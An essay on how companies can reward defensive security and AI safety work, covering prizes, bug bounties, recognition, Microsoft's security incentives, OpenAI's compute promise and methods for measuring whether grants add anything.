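A very prestigious award may make its winner less productive. The Fields Medal is the top prize in mathematics, and only people under about 40 can win it. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 medallists with 43 highly cited mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the medal. Both groups published three or four papers a year until the medallists won or the others became too old to win. After that, the medallists published about 0.9 to 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, a fall of roughly a fifth. They were also less likely to write exceptionally well-cited papers. About half of the fall came from medallists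 trying unfamiliar fields, where each paper takes longer.

Selection could explain some of the decline in medallists' output if the judges chose them during unusually good years that would have ended anyway. Borjas and Doran tried to rule this out by choosing a comparison group that had been just as productive. Luck also kept some outstanding mathematicians from winning. According to his obituary, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won in 2002 if he had been born about three weeks later. But everyone in the comparison group had won some major prize, so the study can't show what happens to people who win nothing. It also doesn't measure how hard mathematicians worked in the hope of a medal. Borjas and Doran also cite a study of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics, which found that winners became more productive afterwards.

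A company that wants more work from the people it honours should choose newcomers. A celebrated cryptographer will probably not do more cryptography because she won an award, though the award might give her the freedom to try AI safety.

### Medals as a mark of quality

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual shows where inventors competed for cash and medals. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the 15,032 inventions that competed between 1839 and 1939. The Society announced the awards a year ahead, which made them inducement prizes. Its engineers tested the machines, sometimes on working farms. The cash covered only about a third of the price of a single machine. Winners could gain more by advertising the Society's approval to farmers.

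The table shows how entries and patents in a category of machinery changed with the awards on offer. Inventors had to pay £50 to renew a patent after three years, so renewed patents were probably more valuable. The estimates for cash don't account for the medals on offer, or vice versa.

| Change in the awards on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
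| Twice as much cash | +7% | Less than +1% | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +16% | +23% |

The patent figures cover only 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its award categories on a fixed three-year cycle, regardless of where inventions were occurring. In most periods, it could offer its best awards in whichever field was already advancing fastest, so a rise in patents there would not show that the awards had caused it. Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents from either cash or medals.

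The advantage of medals over money is also less certain than the table suggests. Once the researchers accounted for cash prizes in the same category, most of the medal effects became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a gold medal still increased patents by about 12%. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole period, so the estimates for them rest on few cases. Comparing one gold medal, the Society's highest honour, with a doubling of the cash also doesn't show how much money would have had the same effect.

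Some inventors may have patented their machines only because they were about to show them in public. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors merely switched to the categories with awards, but could not rule out that some delayed their work until their own category had awards.

The Society's medals were valuable partly because it was willing to withhold them. In 1877 its judges tested corn-binding machines and decided that none deserved the gold medal. They awarded it a year later to an improved machine. The trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year in the 1870s. A company can have a medal made for very little, but people will trust the medal only if the company also pays for testing.

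Other historical evidence is less encouraging. *Prestige and Profit* matched several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts in London with patent records. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes, which the society at first refused to give for patented inventions. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, surveyed awards in Britain, France and the United States and concluded that they had several flaws in design and practice. Competition from patents matters less for defensive work that nobody would buy, because researchers have no more profitable option. But an award open only to published research will miss defences that companies sell or keep private.

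### Drawing other researchers to a subject

Research topics tend to grow after a scientist who works on them wins a prize. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) covers 405 prizes and 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. It compares each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at about the same rate for ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers a year than the others, 37% more scientists publishing on the topic for the first time, and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists.

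If prizes caused even half of this growth, they would be a cheap way to move people into a neglected field, since Myers found that doing this with research funding is very expensive. Research funding doesn't seem to explain the growth. Among the quarter of topics that had NIH funding, the prizewinning topics had received no more of it than the others before the prize, and their funding did not rise afterwards.

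Jin and colleagues do not claim that prizes caused the growth. Their matching accounts for a topic's past, but judges also hear about unpublished results and can often tell when a field is about to grow. The timing adds to this doubt, because the winning topics began to outgrow their matches in the year after the prize, which is very soon for researchers to change subject, finish a study and publish it. The study also linked a prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, so the judges may not have had some of the "winning" topics in mind. About 40% of the winning topics did not outgrow their matches.

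Prizewinning topics grew most when the winner had started working on them recently. They also grew somewhat more when the prize was limited to one discipline or came with money. These patterns suggest that a company should honour recent work in a named subject, such as defences for AI agents, instead of lifetime contributions to computer science. The patterns could also reflect selection, because young topics have more room to grow.

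Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, found a similar pattern after the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 in London, where judges honoured the best exhibits. American patenting then rose 40% more for the prize-winning technologies than for other exhibits, even after they adjusted for earlier trends and patent quality. They also looked at technologies featured on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity may be an important reason why such prizes work. If so, a company could get some of the benefit without a prize, by explaining good defensive work to a wide audience. But judges and magazine editors both look for promising subjects, so neither comparison fully rules out that the technologies they chose would have drawn more patents anyway.

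### Bug hunters' motives

People who look for security flaws seem to care less about reputation than many companies assume. According to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), they cared most about money, both in general and when choosing between bounty programmes, and they also valued the chance to learn. Reputation mattered much less, although earlier work had suggested otherwise.

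This seems to contradict Moussouris, who said that many of the people reporting flaws to Microsoft wanted recognition as well as money. But both groups were partly self-selected. Microsoft had no general bounty at the time, so it heard mainly from people willing to report flaws without pay, while the later study asked people who hunt for bounties. Reputation can also lead to a job, so someone who cares only about money may still want public credit.

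The hunters complained mainly that companies communicated badly, by replying slowly, disputing the severity of flaws and mishandling appeals. They also cared about legal protection. A company with these problems should fix them before it builds a hall of fame. It could also help hunters who want to learn by explaining why it rejected a report or how it repaired the flaw, which would take an engineer perhaps half an hour.

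### Forms of recognition a company can offer

The simplest form of recognition is **named credit**. When a company repairs a flaw, it usually publishes an advisory, a notice describing the problem and what users should do about it. The company can name the person who found the flaw in this advisory. It should also name whoever wrote and reviewed the repair, since otherwise only the attack gets public credit. It should use a pseudonym for anyone who prefers one. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that pseudonymous recognition can still motivate people, although it will do less for their careers.

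AI companies can give similar credit in a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The card should list who tested what, for how long and with what access, and link to each tester's own report. A general thank-you to external testers is of little use to a tester looking for a job. Companies should ask testers to approve any sentence that describes their conclusions, because testers who are named may otherwise seem to endorse a release they had doubts about.

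Secrecy makes it harder to credit researchers, but rarely impossible. A company that forbids a researcher from describing a jailbreak could still publicly confirm that she found a serious one, and release the details later if the danger passes.

A **hall of fame** collects these credits on one page. Ranking people by the number of reports would favour those who send many minor ones, which AI tools have made easy. The company could instead rank by confirmed severity, count repairs as well as discoveries, and start a new list each year so that newcomers have a chance to rank near the top.

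**Sponsored paper awards** reach academics, for whom a line on a CV may matter more than a place on a company's website. The company can pay for the award and let the conference choose the winner. An award given soon after publication draws the most attention to a new subject, but it may honour a defence that soon fails, as the BlueHat winner did. Waiting perhaps two years is safer. The company could also honour papers that carefully test other people's defences, including papers that find a defence works.

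**Co-authorship** is the credit that universities understand best. It suits an outsider who helped a company's researchers build or test a defence, but not an independent evaluator of the company's product, who would then have a reason to avoid embarrassing her co-authors. Evaluators should publish alone or with other outsiders.

These credits help a career only if employers count them. A company can say in its job advertisements that it values accepted repairs, well-maintained security tools and careful attempts to reproduce others' results, and train interviewers to assess them. If it hires a project's only active maintainer, it should let her keep working on the project so that the project doesn't lose its maintainer. Promoting existing staff raises similar questions.

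### How recognition goes wrong

Judges find it safest to honour people whom everybody already admires. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that as scientific prizes multiplied, they became concentrated in a fairly small network of elite scientists and the people they had trained. Employers learn little from such awards because they already know the winners' names. Harms avoided such winners when he chose the first corrigibility prizes, and a company could do something similar by restricting an award to people within, say, seven years of their first publication. It should allow for career breaks, since a fixed cut-off can exclude people as arbitrarily as the Fields Medal's age limit does.

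An award can also become an advertisement for its sponsor. A company might honour only work that praises its safeguards, or announce the winners just before it releases a risky model. Researchers will soon notice, and employers will then find the award better evidence of a winner's connections than of her ability. Independent judges help, provided the rules explicitly allow them to honour research that criticises the sponsor. The company could also publish the shortlist and the judges' reasons, so that outsiders can see which work was passed over and why.

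Awards lose value when there are too many of them, and Gallus warns organisations to use them sparingly. Her own scheme shows that an award's value also depends heavily on how rare recipients believe it is. She gave the award to about 40% of the newcomers who passed her screening, but winners read in their message that there had been more than 4,000 potential candidates that month. A company whose rules and shortlists are public can't rely on winners overestimating how selective an award is. It could thank people often for useful contributions, reserve awards for a few, and leave an award vacant in a weak year, as the agricultural judges did.

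The most harmful mistake is to offer only recognition to someone who needs income. The Wikipedia contributors who won awards had spare time to use. A volunteer software maintainer with a full-time job and 50 unread security reports does not, and an award may bring her more users and more reports. Recognition can be enough when people already want to do the work and can afford to do it unpaid. For example, the curl project kept receiving good reports after it stopped paying rewards for them. Otherwise, the company should pay for the work and also give public credit.

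A token payment may be the worst choice. Gallus cites research suggesting that small sums often motivate volunteers less than no money at all. If a company can't afford a fair fee for a week's work, it might do better to send the researcher a well-informed letter of thanks than to send $50.

### Testing recognition in safety research

None of the five award studies covers computer security or AI safety. They measure patents, papers and edits, which could all increase without making any system safer. None of them measures hiring, so they don't test the plausible idea that public credit leads to jobs in defensive research. A company could begin to test this by asking its own recruiters to rate pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they mention a defensive award.

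A bounty programme could also copy the Wikipedia experiment by giving a public award to a random half of the people who have just had a first report or repair accepted, then counting how many in each group contribute again within a year. It would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 42% in the share who contribute again. Google's programme paid 632 researchers in 2023, so it would need more than two years to find 1,500 even if all of them were newcomers. HackerOne could probably do it sooner by pooling several companies' programmes.

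## Rewarding defensive work inside the company

A company's own staff do far more defensive work than the outsiders it rewards. Microsoft paid about $20 million in bounties in the year to June 2026. A year earlier, it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its main security programme, according to its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). If each engineer cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the programme would cost $6.8 billion, or 340 times the bounties. Even if Microsoft counted five times too many engineers, it would cost 68 times the bounties.

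Internal rewards also affect how well outside schemes work, because employees decide how quickly to repair a reported flaw, which experiments get scarce chips, whom to hire and what to publish. Delaney and colleagues note that companies keep some safety research private because it would help competitors, and leave other work unpublished because writing a paper takes effort. Counting papers and shared tools toward promotion could encourage employees to write up more of their work, but probably wouldn't lead companies to release research that would help competitors.

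### How a bonus for features reduces prevention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay people whose jobs combine work that is easy to measure with work that isn't. In one of their examples, paying teachers for their pupils' test scores may lead them to drill basic skills more and teach creative thinking less, because the tests don't measure it.

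The same can happen to an engineer who divides her time between building new features and preventing breaches. Suppose she works 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she spends them (all figures here are invented). Her first 30 hours on features are worth $200 each to the company, and any further hours are worth $100 each. Her first ten hours on prevention are worth $250 each, and any further hours are worth nothing. The company asks for 30 hours of features and ten of prevention.

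The company then offers her a bonus of 10% of the value of her features. It can't measure her prevention work, so she drops it and works five extra hours to earn more.

| Pay | Hours on features | Hours on prevention | Value of features | Value of all her work | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 30 | 10 | $6,000 | $8,500 | None |
| Salary and bonus | 45 | 0 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $750 |

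The output that managers can see rises by 25%, but the company is $1,750 a week worse off after paying the bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus when an employer can measure only one of two tasks. The bonus rate is proportional to B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the number of hours each extra hour on the measured task takes from the unmeasured one. The rate is lower if the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes risk.

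In the example, 15 extra hours of feature work displaced 10 hours of prevention, so k, the hours of prevention lost per extra hour of feature work, is about 0.67. Each extra hour gained the company $100 but lost it about $167 (0.67 × $250), so it should not have offered the bonus. If k were 0.2, the loss would be only $50 and some bonus would make sense. k can even be negative, for instance if the automatic tests an engineer writes to finish her features faster also catch security flaws.

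One remedy is to pay for prevention too, but prevention is hard to measure well. Suppose a team can cut the chance of a serious breach this year from 10% to 5%. If each member gets a $10,000 bonus for a year without a breach, reducing the risk earns them only $500 more on average, and a team that did nothing would still collect the bonus nine times out of ten. Counting repaired flaws depends less on luck but encourages people to pick the easy ones.

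Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two alternatives. The employer can weaken the reward for the competing task, or even pay a flat salary. This works only if people will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. The employer can also put hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. Four engineers on flat salaries would supply 120 hours of feature work and 40 of prevention a week. If three worked only on features, with a bonus, and the fourth only on prevention, with a salary, the company would get 135 hours of feature work and the same 40 of prevention.

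Assigning security to separate staff has a drawback in software, because the person who wrote the code can often secure it with the least effort, and a specialist who finds a flaw still has to persuade her to change it. A flat salary may not solve the problem either if the company promotes people for launching features, because promotion then acts as a large, delayed bonus.

The paper's evidence comes from other industries. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents when they found individual sales hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show how strongly a software engineer would respond to a bonus.

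### Microsoft's security failures

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the attack.

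The hackers used a stolen signing key to forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed this because it had trouble strengthening the system that managed such keys. A second flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open government and business accounts. The State Department discovered the intrusion with the help of a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence.

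Retiring an old key is the sort of work that a company neglects when it rewards visible output. Microsoft's delay in retiring its key also had technical causes, so it doesn't prove that incentives were to blame. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found a wider pattern of Microsoft decisions that gave security investment and risk management too little priority. It called the company's security culture "inadequate" and noted that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

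The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive hold senior officers accountable for a public plan with deadlines. It also suggested the company consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements, so that the two would not compete for resources. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's first alternative, because an engineer with no feature deadline loses less by working on security.

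### Security in every employee's review

Microsoft had launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported. *Security above all else* (Bell, 2024) cited the Board's findings when the company expanded the initiative the following May. Microsoft said it would tie part of senior executives' pay to security and place a deputy security chief in each product group. Chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to put security first when it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying a feature.

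In August 2024, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, according to GeekWire, which published the internal memo. Part of the priority is the same for everyone, and employees can add a part specific to their role. They discuss their progress with a manager, usually two or three times a year. Reviews affect bonuses, but Microsoft did not specify how much the security priority would count.

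That omission makes the policy hard to judge. A manager might use security only as a tiebreaker between candidates for promotion, or might refuse to promote anyone who has neglected it. A more informative policy would describe work that deserves promotion, such as retiring an old key on schedule or removing the cause of a whole class of flaws. Security engineers from another group could assess this work, since the employee's own manager may also have a launch to deliver.

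### Security in executive pay

ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that Microsoft promised to base a third of the individual-performance part of executives' bonuses on security. The board's pay committee would make the assessment with input from an independent third party, which Microsoft did not name.

For Nadella, this was 10% of his target cash bonus in the year to June 2025. The amounts in the table are calculated from the percentages and payments that Microsoft published.

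| Part of Nadella's target pay | Target | What determines the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus for financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
| Bonus for products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | The board's judgement |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth and returns to shareholders |

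Security therefore made up 1.25% of his target pay. The board scored him at 140% of target on security, out of a possible 200%, so he received about $1.05 million for it. Security was the lowest of his three operational scores. A 2% larger stock award would have been worth almost as much to him as the entire security payment.

The stock award might reward security indirectly, because a serious breach could drive away customers. The effect seems to have been weak after the 2023 attack. In the quarter after the Board's report, Microsoft's revenue rose 15% and its profit 10%. Customers who rely on Microsoft for email and many other services can't easily leave, so the risk of losing sales is a poor substitute for rewarding security directly.

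GeekWire's *Satya Nadella's pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) reports that Nadella's bonus for the year in which the Board criticised the company was $5.2 million after he requested a reduction. That was $2.3 million below target, about three times what a security score of zero would have cost him under the later formula.

Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* reports that Nadella was due $90.6 million for the year to June 2026, down from $96.4 million. It attributes his failure to earn a full bonus to falling revenue at Xbox, Microsoft's gaming business.

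The timing of a bonus matters as well as its size. Microsoft postponed retiring the signing key in 2021, but hackers did not use it against these customers until 2023, after executives had received their 2021 bonuses. Microsoft can reclaim pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but poor maintenance may involve neither. A company could hold back half of each security bonus for three years and cancel that half if an investigation finds that the executive ignored a known weakness. An automatic penalty for any breach would be less fair and would give executives a reason to conceal breaches.

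### Results at Microsoft

Microsoft's progress figures mainly measure effort. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that 50,000 employees had taken part in its security academy. To justify Nadella's security score, the board also cited the 34,000 engineers, new work with European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. It said Microsoft had made measurable progress on identity systems and threat detection, but its explanation gave no figures for either.

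Outside evidence on results is limited but less favourable. In July 2025, days after the end of the year for which the board gave Nadella 140%, attackers broke into organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on their own servers. Attackers could get around Microsoft's first fix, so the company had to issue emergency updates. Large software companies will always have flaws, and Microsoft may have prevented others, so one failure doesn't show that the initiative achieved nothing. But it is a reason for the board to report how often fixes fail, as well as how many people have worked on security.

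Better measures would include the age of the oldest key still in use, the share of serious flaws fixed on time, and the share of intrusions that Microsoft found before a customer did. The company could publish these figures without telling attackers where the weaknesses are.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, spread over four years. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which later launched a grant program called Fast Grants for outside researchers.

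The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing that OpenAI had already secured. If that was 100 units and OpenAI had 1,000 two years later, it could keep the promise with 20 units in total, but anyone who remembered the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing would expect 200. It was also unclear how much the team should receive each year.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never come close to providing 20%. Unnamed sources may have grievances, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI does not seem to have published the usage figures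 that could settle the matter.

OpenAI's leaders disputed that the company had abandoned safety. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that it had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they were willing to delay releases to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI presented the reorganisation as a way to integrate safety research more deeply into its other research.

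Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can influence its design and learn about problems early, but they may also drift towards work that helps the next product, which earns more credit. The Superalignment team's jobs were separate from product work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure, but the team still had to compete for chips. A separate team needs its own computing budget, or the company's rewards for product work will still limit what it can do.

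In September 2024, OpenAI strengthened its board's oversight by giving an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay a release over safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The power to stop a dangerous product does not supply chips for research whose benefits are years away, or get anyone promoted for doing that research.

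### Moving people after an incident

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and security work. A transfer like this can help within weeks, while hiring the same number of specialists might take a year. Product work also no longer competes for the engineers' time, as long as managers stop expecting them to do it.

A transfer does not create a lasting incentive, though. If 150 engineers stay for three months, they supply about 38 years of work. A permanent team of 40 would supply slightly more every year, and its members would have time to become experts. If colleagues who stayed on the product win the promotions at the next review, few engineers will volunteer for another transfer. A company that announces a transfer should say how long it will last, what work has stopped, and how many of the jobs will become permanent.

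Microsoft began its reforms in response to attacks, but made them more lasting by writing them into annual reviews and bonuses. Even formal programmes can fade. Bill Gates made security a company-wide priority in 2002 with the Trustworthy Computing initiative, and 22 years later the Board found that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

### Which commitments outsiders can check

An internal promise is easier to break when nobody outside the company can tell. The table compares the main kinds of commitment, assuming the company adds no special audits or penalties.

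| Commitment | What outsiders can verify | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of computing | Very little, because usage records are private | Usually nothing formal; at OpenAI, staff complained publicly after the team's leaders had resigned |
| Promotion criteria | The written policy, if the company publishes it, but rarely how managers apply it | Employees can appeal or leave |
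| Executive bonuses | At a listed American company, the stated criteria and top executives' total pay, but often not the evidence behind a score | Shareholders can object in an advisory vote, which does not bind the board |
| Authority to delay a release | Who holds it and any delay the company announces, but not the warnings it overruled | Depends on whether a regulator or court can enforce it |
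| Published spending | The total, if an auditor checks it against a clear definition | A cut becomes visible; false figures may bring legal trouble |

Spending is the easiest of these to verify, but a company can inflate the figure by labeling other work as safety work, a practice called safetywashing. A company should publish its definition of safety work and separately list the work it expects to earn money from.

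Authority to delay a release is the only commitment in the table that can directly stop a harmful product. It works best when the pay of those who hold it doesn't depend on the product's success, and when the company must publish its reasons for overruling them. Promotion criteria are much harder for outsiders to check, but they probably affect more of the everyday decisions that prevent harm. A company could make them more credible by publishing promotion rates for its security and safety staff alongside those for its product engineers, adjusted for seniority.

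If a company reserves a share of its computing for safety research, the share is much easier to verify when it is defined precisely. For example, the company could reserve 10% of the chip-hours it uses each quarter for a list of safety projects and let an outside auditor read the usage records. If it used ten million chip-hours in a quarter and the projects got only 600,000, it would have to give them another 400,000 in the next quarter before starting a new large training run. The rule should count only hours the safety team could use, because otherwise the company could reach 10% by offering chips at short notice, or too few at a time for a large experiment.

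## Telling whether an incentive added anything

An auditor can check that a company paid its grants or gave its safety team the promised chips, but not whether the money or chips changed what anyone did. Additionality is the part of the output that would not have existed without the incentive. No company appears to have published an estimate of it for the grant schemes described earlier.

### Four outcomes that look alike

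Suppose a company announces that its fund has produced ten papers on defending AI agents. Some may be new work by people who would otherwise have been improving shopping recommendations. Some may have replaced other useful research, for example if a researcher dropped a study of tampered training data to write about agents. Others would have been written anyway with money from another grant. The rest may be relabeled work, such as a project to make agents finish more tasks that now has "safety" in its title.

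Moved work can still be worth paying for if the new topic is more neglected than the old one. The last two outcomes add nothing, and they can make up much of a scheme's apparent success. Most American states give tax credits to angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell reports that these credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18%, but did not seem to create jobs or new high-tech firms. Investors often claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway. Some of the "angels" were insiders or relatives of the founder, whose informal stakes were now called angel investments.

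### A fund that claims 64 papers

In an invented example, a $5 million fund supports 40 of 200 applicants. Over the next three years, the winners publish an average of 1.6 papers each on the fund's topic, for a total of 64 papers at about $78,000 each. The applicants who ranked just below them publish an average of 1.1 without the fund's money. If the winners would have done the same, 44 of the 64 papers would have appeared anyway, and the fund added only 20, at $250,000 each.

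That comparison is fair only if the near-miss applicants were as promising as the winners. The best winners would probably have published more than 1.1 papers without a grant, so the fund should focus on the winners who only just succeeded. It should also search for both groups' papers in the same way, instead of relying on reports from the winners and a quick web search for the near-miss applicants.

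The near-miss applicants' output must also be a good estimate of what the winners would have produced without the grant. If the winners hired away the near-miss applicants' assistants, those applicants would publish less and the fund would look more effective than it was. If the near-miss applicants found money elsewhere, the comparison would measure the grant's benefit over that other funding rather than over no funding.

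The figure of 20 includes papers that researchers wrote instead of other useful work. Suppose the winners published an average of 0.3 fewer papers on other useful subjects than the near-miss applicants did. Then 12 of the 20 papers replaced other useful ones, and the fund increased the total by only eight, at $625,000 each.

Luck could also affect the result. If each group has 40 people and their paper counts vary only by chance (following a Poisson distribution), the 95% interval runs from about zero to 40 additional papers. The fund's best estimate is 20, but it can't be confident that it added any.

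### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

A larger fund can make this comparison more carefully with a regression discontinuity design. Reviewers rank every application, and the fund pays for the best ones until the money runs out. A few years later, it plots the results of all applicants, funded or not, against their rank. Results will usually decline gradually down the ranking, because reviewers can partly spot good work. Applicants' quality should not fall sharply exactly at the funding line, so the size of any sudden drop there estimates the effect of the grant. Wang and colleagues used the same idea in their study of Google's bounties, with the date the bounties increased in place of the funding line.

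The method fails if somebody moves the funding cutoff to include a favourite. The US Department of Energy avoided this problem in its grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would win, then sent the rankings to a separate office. Howell (2017) used these rankings in *Financing Innovation* to study the grants' effects.

A first-stage award from the U.S. Department of Energy, worth up to $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Howell's earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. In a report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), Howell estimated that the award also increased revenue by 15%, employment by 19%, and patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them,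 by about 250%. The money seems to have helped by paying for prototypes rather than by persuading investors that the government had picked a good firm.

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applications for the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000 and found a much smaller effect among academics. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a rise of 7%. Their explanation is that rejected applicants found another funder. If so, an extra paper doesn't cost $1.7 million, because each NIH grant also freed another funder's money for somebody else.

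The two results probably differ because established biomedical scientists who were turned down could apply elsewhere, while many young energy firms could not. The energy grants also had more effect on firms that were short of money, and the effect on patents fell by about a fifth with each previous award. A company that wants to fund work that would not otherwise happen should therefore look for capable applicants with few other sources of money, and be wary of those who win grants from many funders.

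Larger awards did not have proportionally larger effects. The energy department's second-stage award, worth up to $1 million, doubled citation-weighted patents but had no clear effect on employment or revenue. Each second-stage competition had too few applicants for Howell to compare firms on either side of the award cutoff, so she used a simpler comparison that probably overstates the award's effect. Nearly 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and a disproportionate number of those firms had already raised venture capital.

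A cutoff comparison requires many applicants and provides little evidence about those far from the cutoff. The average first-stage competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners, so Howell combined competitions from 1995 to 2013, with more than 4,500 firms. A comparison based on one round of the AI Safety Fund, with 11 grantees, could detect only a very large effect.

### Drawing lots among similar proposals

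A lottery requires fewer assumptions. Suppose reviewers of 200 proposals agree that 20 are outstanding and 120 are too weak to fund, but can't confidently separate the remaining 60. The company funds the 20 outstanding proposals and, with money for 20 more, draws lots among the 60. Later it compares the 20 lottery winners with the 40 losers. Because chance alone decided who won, any consistent difference in their results comes from the grant. Gallus's Wikipedia award was assigned in much the same way.

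According to Howell's overview for NBER, people who run such programmes are usually reluctant to experiment. Leaving a researcher's income to chance can seem unfair, and some applicants will object. But if reviewers can't tell two proposals apart, ranking one above the other also depends partly on luck, but less openly. The company should explain the lottery in its call for proposals and have someone outside the grant team make the draw. It will learn nothing about the 20 outstanding proposals, and will probably have to combine several rounds before the groups are large enough to compare.

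### Introducing a scheme in stages

A company that plans to help everyone eventually can measure the effect of its help by choosing at random who gets it first. Suppose it will pay for maintainers' time at 60 free software projects, with 30 starting in January and the rest in July. By the end of June, the average time to repair a serious flaw has fallen from 60 days to 40 in the first group and from 60 to 52 in the second. The second group's time fell by eight days without payments, perhaps because of better AI tools or fewer reports, so the payments account for about 12 days of the first group's 20-day fall.

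Comparing funded projects with a second group that gets its money later works for schemes with quick results. It works badly for a new defence, because the second group would have to wait years. The waiting projects may also put off repairs until the money arrives, which would exaggerate the benefit. The Google bounty study was a weaker version of this design, because Google chose which programme's rewards to raise instead of picking at random.

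| Design | Can a company use records it already holds? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff comparison | Yes, if it kept the scores of rejected applicants | Covers only applicants near the line |
| Lottery | Only if it drew lots in an earlier round | Covers only the proposals in the draw |
| Staged introduction | Yes, if different products or teams joined at different times | Those that joined first may have differed from the rest |

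Most companies should start with the cutoff comparison, because they can apply it to grants they have already made. They only need to find out what the rejected applicants did next, much of which is public.

### Better measures than papers and bug counts

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. Howell and four colleagues studied university researchers whose federal funding had fallen. These researchers became twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, but they published less and were nearly half as likely to found a high-tech company. This was partly because they shifted to private funders, who have more interest in owning the results. Anyone who counted only patents would have concluded that the cuts encouraged innovation.

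Paper counts have a similar weakness. They rise when researchers split one study into three papers, and a defence that nobody installs counts as much as one that protects millions of people. Bug counts can rise because people are looking harder, AI tools are producing more minor reports, or the software has got worse.

Adoption is closer to what a company wants. Howell and her colleagues studied the US Air Force's grants to small firms and checked whether the military later used the technology. Winning a competition that let firms propose anything made military use more likely, while winning one with a tightly specified topic had no measurable effect. For a software defence, the company could count the organisations that still have it switched on a year after installing it. Adoption data can be hard to get, though. Howell had none for her energy study, so she used revenue instead.

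People also adopt weak defences that are easy to install, so the company should measure whether defences hold up against new attacks, as well as how widely they are adopted. It could retest each funded defence a year after release, just as it would retest a prize-winning one. It could also run the same test on defences from applicants who narrowly missed funding, which would show whether the funded ones were any better.

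The natural measure for repairs is the time from a report to an installed fix, but an average of those times leaves out flaws that nobody has repaired. If a project repairs four of ten flaws in ten days each and leaves the other six open for 200 days, its average repair time is still ten days. The share repaired within 90 days, 40% in this case, is harder to manipulate.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

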